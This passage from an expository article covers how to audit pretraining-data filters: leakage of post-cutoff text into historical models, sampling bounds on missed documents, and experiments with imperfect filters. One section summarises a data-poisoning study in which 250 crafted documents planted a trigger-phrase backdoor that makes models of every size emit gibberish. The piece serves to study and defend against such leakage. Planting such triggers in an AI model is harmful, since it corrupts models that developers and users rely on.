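The filter did poorly on this source, even though late documents made up only 0.04% of what remained. It removed 277 documents and missed between 90 and 1,116 late ones. Even if all 277 were late, its recall was between 20% and 75%.

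The upper limit also does not cover the other 99% of the corpus. If a random sample of 7,500 of the 291,655 scanned documents contained no late ones, it would show that at most 0.04% of the scanned documents are late. Since 94% of them are issues of periodicals, a labeller could usually find the date on the front page. At one document a minute, the audit would take about 125 hours.

### Does the trained model reveal the leak?

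Developers can also test the trained model for knowledge of events after the cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They had filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic word sequences, but when they asked who was US president in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It could also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

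Nobody could have written about the United Nations before 1931, so this is strong evidence of late text. Roosevelt's name alone would be weaker evidence, because he was already a prominent politician in 1930 and a model might guess it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how well models can guess by giving them only a date and asking whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. The score was the probability that a model rated a random high-growth quarter above a random low-growth one, which would be 50% for blind guessing. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored about 60% on quarters from 2012 to 2024. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a suspect model with models that can't know the answers, instead of with chance.

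A model can also acquire late knowledge after its corpus has been filtered. Levine and colleagues trained the chat version of Talkie with feedback from a modern Claude model, which they say inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic. Testing the base model, before this training, rules out the feedback as the source of any late knowledge.

Evidence of a leak is most useful if developers can trace its source. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model nevertheless contained information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an early version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues found probable sources for both in American serials, one on mineral resources and the other the journal of the House of Representatives. The filter dated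 all volumes by the year their series began, 1882 for the first and 1789 for the second, so it let later volumes through. The source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, remains unknown.

The leaks in the Polish and Chinese corpora had a similar cause. The library assigned the Proust translation to Proust's period rather than his translator's, and the label on the medical classic fit the main text but not the notes. Once developers know about such a mismatch, they can check every serial, translation or annotated edition in the corpus, not just those they happened to find through the model.

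When a model shows no late knowledge, the result is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and a modern language model judged the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the right year, and the table gives those results in brackets.

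| Model | Cutoff | Recall of earlier events | Recall of later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best tuned version | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 1913 | 0.9% (6.1%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

By the strict standard, the best version of TypewriterLM recalled one of 1,168 later events, but it recalled only 6.2% of the earlier ones, which its corpus was supposed to cover. At that rate, it would have recalled only about 72 of the later events even if the corpus had covered them just as well. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but only because it recalls almost nothing. Luo and colleagues note that a model from the same project still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie recalled a third of the earlier events and none of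 the 1,025 later ones by the strict standard, although its developers know that late text got through the filter.

Kocur tested the Polish models on 14 modern words that the filter had never used, such as "penicillin", "radar" and "helicopter". The largest model predicted these words as poorly as the filter's own markers, needing about 4 bits per byte to encode either kind, compared with 0.9 for words of the period. This suggests that little ordinary modern text got through the filter. The result is not evidence about the Proust translations, which have no particular reason to contain the test words.

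Liu used a similar measure on a history of China's last dynasty, the Qing, compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model, passages about events after 1840 were 38% harder for Lüshi-1840 to predict than passages about events up to 1820. Four modern models showed almost no such difference. The measure therefore detects the model's cutoff, but not the late text that Liu had already found in the corpus.

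In another of Liu's experiments, adding 34.3 million characters of later court records and books to a smaller model's corpus, an increase of 2.7%, cut the difference from 33% to 16%. The four late books contain 0.64 million characters. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text added, they would change the result by about 0.3 percentage points, less than the 0.5-point difference between two training runs on the same corpus.

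Adding known late text in this way is like planting target documents, except that the effect is measured in the model. It shows how much leakage a test can detect. In a second test, Liu asked models to match historical people with their courtesy names, the formal names that educated Chinese people took as adults. This test did not detect the later records at all, as the smaller model scored 34% for people born after 1840 both with and without them.

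Only one of Liu's tests detected the late nineteenth-century text in the first, badly contaminated corpus. In that test, Liu gave the model a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, and it ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation. Lüshi-1840 ranks that character 203rd. According to Liu, none of the tests would detect the late text still in the corpus.

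Finding no leakage on a few well-known facts doesn't show that a whole corpus is free of it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests models with yearly cutoffs on US presidents and major events, and concludes that the training text contains "no evidence of leakage". The models gave the right answer for 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events from before their cutoffs, so the test would probably detect widespread leakage, but it can't rule out pages on other subjects written after the cutoff.

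When developers have released the corpus, searching it is more reliable. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the indexed training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for 14-word passages from US Federal Reserve documents. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The latest match was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. They also tried a membership score, which uses the model's word predictions to estimate whether the model was trained on a text. Among documents of the same type and year, the score could not reliably distinguish those in the corpus from those outside it.

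Estimates of a model's cutoff from its word predictions are also rough. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), one such method was off by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models, so it is unlikely to detect a few books published after a corpus's date limit.

### Topics without a date

Most of these audit methods also work for topic filters. The developer of a biology filter could search the kept set for technical terms that aren't on the keyword list, check the sources that the filter screened less strictly, and trace any suspicious knowledge in the trained model back to a type of document. The type of each confirmed miss would suggest where to look next.

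Targets are harder to label when they are defined by topic instead of date. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes how developers removed passages about the Earth's orbit, Galileo, Copernicus and related ideas from a general corpus to train a historical model on astronomy from before Copernicus. An auditor can search for Copernicus by name, but has to judge whether a poem that puts the sun at the centre of the world is a target, because the poem's date isn't enough to decide.

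Such judgements can differ widely, as Kocur found when testing whether the Polish models produce prejudiced text. Five modern language models judged the same 301 passages by the same written criterion, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. If two judges differed that much on the misses in the running example, one would count 2,000 and the other 12,600, giving the filter a recall of 98% or 89%. Luo and colleagues face the same difficulty with social attitudes from after 1913, which may have leaked into TypewriterLM but are much harder to recognise than a date.

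Documents on a topic also needn't share any other feature. All text from after 1918 has a writer who was alive after 1918, but text about dangerous biology can come from any author or website and needn't contain any particular term. An auditor of a topic filter therefore can't get an upper limit from catalogue records the way Kocur did, and has to rely on random samples.

The shares of late text left after filtering, such as 0.05% or 0.38%, don't apply to topic filters. A topic filter has one advantage because its targets usually differ from other text in content, while late text in a historical corpus may not. But the date-limited corpora are small enough for one person to search thoroughly. Kocur could read the library's record for every document in a source because there were only 2,714. A web corpus has no such records, and searching a billion pages for a new marker can easily return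 more hits than anyone could read.

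## How much leakage matters, and can an audit rule that much out?

If an auditor labels n random kept documents perfectly and finds no targets, up to 3/n of the kept set could still be targets. The table applies this to the running example, which has 990 million kept documents and 98,000 detected targets. The last column gives the chance that the example filter, which misses 2,000 targets, would produce a sample with no targets.

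| Clean labels | Missed documents that could remain | Lowest recall | Tokens in them, at 840 each | Cost at $20 a label | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.97 million | 3% | 2.5 billion | $20,000 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 297,000 | 25% | 250 million | $200,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 29,700 | 77% | 25 million | $2 million | 82% |
| 1 million | 2,970 | 97% | 2.5 million | $20 million | 13% |
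| 10 million | 297 | 99.7% | 250,000 | $200 million | almost none |

A sample of 10 million would contain about 20 of the example filter's misses.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list is an easier case because its targets are common. The list kept about 375 million pretraining documents, with no further check. If an auditor labelled 10,000 of them and found no targets, up to about 113,000 could remain. The list flagged an estimated 3.9 million targets, so its recall would be at least 97%, compared with 25% for the example filter after the same amount of labelling. The auditor would probably find some targets, though. If the list's recall on web pages is the reported 98.21%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two targets on average, and would contain none only 15% of the time.

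The same audit result can be reported as a recall of 97%, which sounds excellent, or as 113,000 missed documents, which sounds alarming. Which figure matters depends on how models learn. If a model learns a topic only when the topic makes up a certain share of its training text, the developer needs to know the share that remains. If a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the corpus, the auditor has to rule out that many missed documents. Ruling out L missed documents among K kept ones takes about 3K/L clean labels, so the number of labels grows with the corpus, unlike the number needed for a recall claim. Ruling out 250 missed documents takes about 12 million labels in the running example and 120 million in a corpus ten times as large.

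### Experiments with imperfect filters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured what a model learns when a filter misses a known share of its targets. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to remove. They had created the Spanish stories by machine translation, so they knew exactly which documents were targets and could let through any percentage. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. With 1% of the Spanish text left in, about 7 million tokens, the model already predicted Spanish better than one trained after perfect filtering.

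That 1% is a lot of text by the standards of a filter audit. More than half of the original corpus was Spanish, so the missed stories still made up 1.5% of the filtered corpus. They also repeat much the same common words and grammar, whereas a missed page about a pathogen may contain a fact that appears nowhere else. A model might therefore learn a language from missed documents more easily than a technical subject.

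Filtering did better in a second experiment with more realistic errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They removed the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology, which must have left some biology in articles on medicine and other subjects. The filtered model still predicted biology text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also removing the medicine, chemistry and environment articles hardly changed this figure.

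The paper's main proposal is a training method that tolerates misses. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted material, and the developer deletes that part after training. Documents labelled as targets can change only the reserved part, and unlabelled targets mostly change it too. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) went unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method lost the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training computation. If it works as well in large models, a filter's misses will matter much less, but the models tested are tiny by current standards.

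Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some decisions of their best token classifier, which already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Flipping 10% of the decisions, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first added errors weakened the filter the most, and further errors had less and less effect.

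This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misses, because the flips also removed harmless tokens. Random flips let through a little of every medical subject, while a real filter's misses may cluster in one genre or topic. A model trained on clustered misses could do well on one subject and very poorly on the rest, and its average score on medical text wouldn't show this.

Rathi and Radford showed that a low threshold can make up for a weak classifier in a large enough model. They also compared document filtering with token filtering, which suggests how much leftover passages matter. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, the model trained after document filtering predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. After token filtering, the fraction was about 1/7,000. Document filtering leaves medical passages inside the documents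 it keeps, and these probably explain much of the difference. Some of it may come from the test, since Rathi and Radford used the same labelling method to train the token filter and to remove non-medical words from the test text.

Misses can do much more damage than false alarms. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Most of their training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as correct technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice. Their method uses a small set of clean examples to show the model that it can have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. When they replaced some of the clean examples with contaminated ones, the unwanted trait appeared much more often. Mixing clean examples into the contaminated set had comparatively little effect. Misses probably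 do more damage than false alarms in pretraining too, but the size of the difference may not be the same, because the method repeated each supposedly clean example about five times.

### Foreign languages in English corpora

Developers have known for years that models learn from text left in their training data by accident. GPT-2 picked up some French from stray sentences in English documents, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They ran a language classifier over six corpora used to train supposedly English-only models and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Non-English text made up 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, whose corpus had already been through a filter meant to remove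 it. Both shares are smaller than the error rate of a good language classifier.

The models had apparently learned from this text. After some extra training, RoBERTa could label parts of speech in many languages. Its average score was only 2.65 points below XLM-R's, a model deliberately trained on many languages. RoBERTa also did better in languages with more leftover text in its corpus, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the task.

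This evidence is only a correlation, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't retrain the models without the foreign text. Their token counts could also be too low, because they checked the classifier's precision but not its recall, a weakness that filter evaluations share. In each corpus, they read 200 of the lines that the classifier had labeled non-English, but none that it had labeled English. They concluded that removing all non-English text from a web corpus is probably impossible.

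### 250 crafted documents

The best evidence that a small number of documents can change a large model comes from deliberate data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

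The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on models of every size with 250. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Ruling out 250 missed documents in the running example would require 12 million clean labels and cost about $240 million.

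However, crafted poison is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary leaked text. All 250 poisoned documents train the model to produce gibberish after one particular phrase. The attacker can choose a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no clean document counteracts this training. If a biology filter missed 250 web pages, they would probably cover many subjects, and most wouldn't repeat one another's facts. Producing gibberish takes no knowledge, whereas growing a pathogen takes a great deal. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, a similarly simple behavior that slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

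The comparison can also understate the risk, because a single missed page could contain a complete recipe. The failure of 100 pages of gibberish shouldn't reassure a developer who worries about that.

Shilov and colleagues take the poisoning result to imply that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments are evidence against this. Their larger models were trained on more text, and therefore on more leftover medical text, yet the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. These experiments are better evidence about ordinary leakage than the poisoning result, because they involve real knowledge from real web pages. But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models.

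### Could an audit have caught these amounts?

An auditor who draws documents with probability proportional to their length can use the rule of three to rule out leakage of a given share of the text. The table shows how many clean draws rule out each of the amounts above.

| Leftover text | Share of the training text | Clean draws needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish stories after a filter that misses 1%, Shilov and colleagues | 1.5% | 200 |
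| Non-English text in RoBERTa's data, Blevins and Zettlemoyer | 0.78% | 400 |
| Non-English text in T5's data, Blevins and Zettlemoyer | 0.22% | 1,400 |
| 250 poisoned documents, 600 million parameters, Souly and colleagues | 0.0035% | 86,000 |
| 250 poisoned documents, 13 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues | 0.00016% | 1.9 million |

An audit of 1,400 documents could rule out a leftover share as large as any of the ordinary ones in this table. The misses in the running example make up about 0.0002% of the kept text, less than a thousandth of the smallest of those shares. None of these experiments shows how so little ordinary text affects a model, since the only amounts this small that had a measured effect came from an attacker.

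Fine-tuning attacks give a rough idea of how much text a filtered model needs to catch up, but the estimates vary widely. Glarou and Jaggi trained a filtered model with 1 billion parameters on medical papers, and after 100,000 tokens it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues' model, trained on Wikipedia with biology filtered out, needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers.

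Part of the gap is probably due to differences between the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, which won't help it much in an exam on their contents. The 2,000 missed pages in the running example contain about 1.7 million tokens, which is 17 times the lowest of these three figures and a fiftieth of the next. It is unclear how well such figures apply to pretraining, where the missed pages would be scattered among hundreds of billions of other tokens.

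### What an audit can support

A modest random sample can show that a filter hasn't failed on a large scale, as long as the targets are common. If the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had caught nothing, about one kept document in 100 would be a target, and 300 clean labels would rule that out. In the running example, a filter that caught nothing would leave only one target in 10,000 documents. A sample of 10,000 would still contain no targets 37% of the time, and ruling that failure out would take 30,000 clean labels. Some failures are easier to find without labels. For example, if the filter never ran on some files, the developer can see this by comparing the share of flagged documents across files.

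With more labels, an audit can support a minimum recall, but that minimum depends on the audit's assumptions. For O'Brien and colleagues' list, 10,000 clean labels would show a recall of at least 97% if 3.9 million of the flagged documents are targets and the labellers recognise every target they read. If the labellers recognise only 80% of the missed targets, up to 141,000 could remain and the minimum recall falls to 96.5%. The developer should publish these assumptions and the labellers' definition of a target with the figure.

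Few developers could label enough randomly sampled documents to show that targets are nearly absent, for example that fewer than 250 remain. They would instead have to run another detector over the whole kept set, remove what it finds, and know how much that detector misses. Suppose 100,000 clean labels have shown that the example filter missed at most 29,700 documents. To bring this below 250, the second detector must catch 99.2% of them. The developer could demonstrate this if the detector caught all of about 355 randomly chosen misses. But finding 355 of the filter's misses at random would take about 176 million labels, many times the 12 million needed to rule out 250 directly.

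This approach works only when the developer knows what the detector misses without sampling, as with a search for exact copies of a known file or a cutoff based on crawl dates. No comparable rule exists for a topic such as dangerous biology, so a second scan for such a topic can remove targets but can't prove that few are left.

### Testing the model instead

Developers can also test the trained model instead of the corpus, often for less money. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract. The same money would buy about 24,000 expert labels at $20 each. In the running example, even if all of those labels came back clean, they would guarantee a recall of only 44%.

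In tests, four combinations of filters lowered the average score on two versions of a biology exam from 39.7% to between 29.9% and 31.0%. On the version where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, about as well as guessing.

A model that scores low on a topic can still have latent knowledge of it, which appears only with the right prompt or a little more training. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by training their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a trained model handles a topic, but the filtered models scored no better than before. Shilov and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models further on biology. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training recovered it within 13 million tokens, while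 the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. The slower relearning suggests that the filtered models had never learned most of the material.

However, exams can miss much of what a model has learned. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance on two medical exams. But judging by how well each model predicted medical text, the document-filtered model had the equivalent of more than 200 times as much training as the token-filtered one. Someone who looked only at the exam scores might have concluded that both filters had removed almost all medical knowledge.

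Exams can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology exam. Three other models all answered about a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from one of their two versions of the exam. Shortcuts like these can make it harder to tell whether a model learned from missed documents.

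No set of tests covers everything that someone might try. The poisoned models of Souly and colleagues behave normally until they see the trigger, so they would pass an ordinary evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract. Their filtered models could also answer dangerous-biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer.

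When targets are as rare as in the running example, these tests are still better evidence than any affordable audit for deciding whether to release a particular model. They would be more convincing if developers knew how much leftover text the tests can detect. Shilov and colleagues worked this out for Spanish by training ordinary models with different amounts of Spanish added and measuring how well each predicted the language. The developer of a biology filter could do the same by adding 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 known target documents to the filtered corpus. If the tests could detect 10,000 added documents but not 1,000, a good test result would mean that the filter's misses had taught the model less than 10,000 such documents would. This wouldn't tell the developer how many documents the filter missed, and it would hold only for models of that size and for the kind of document added.
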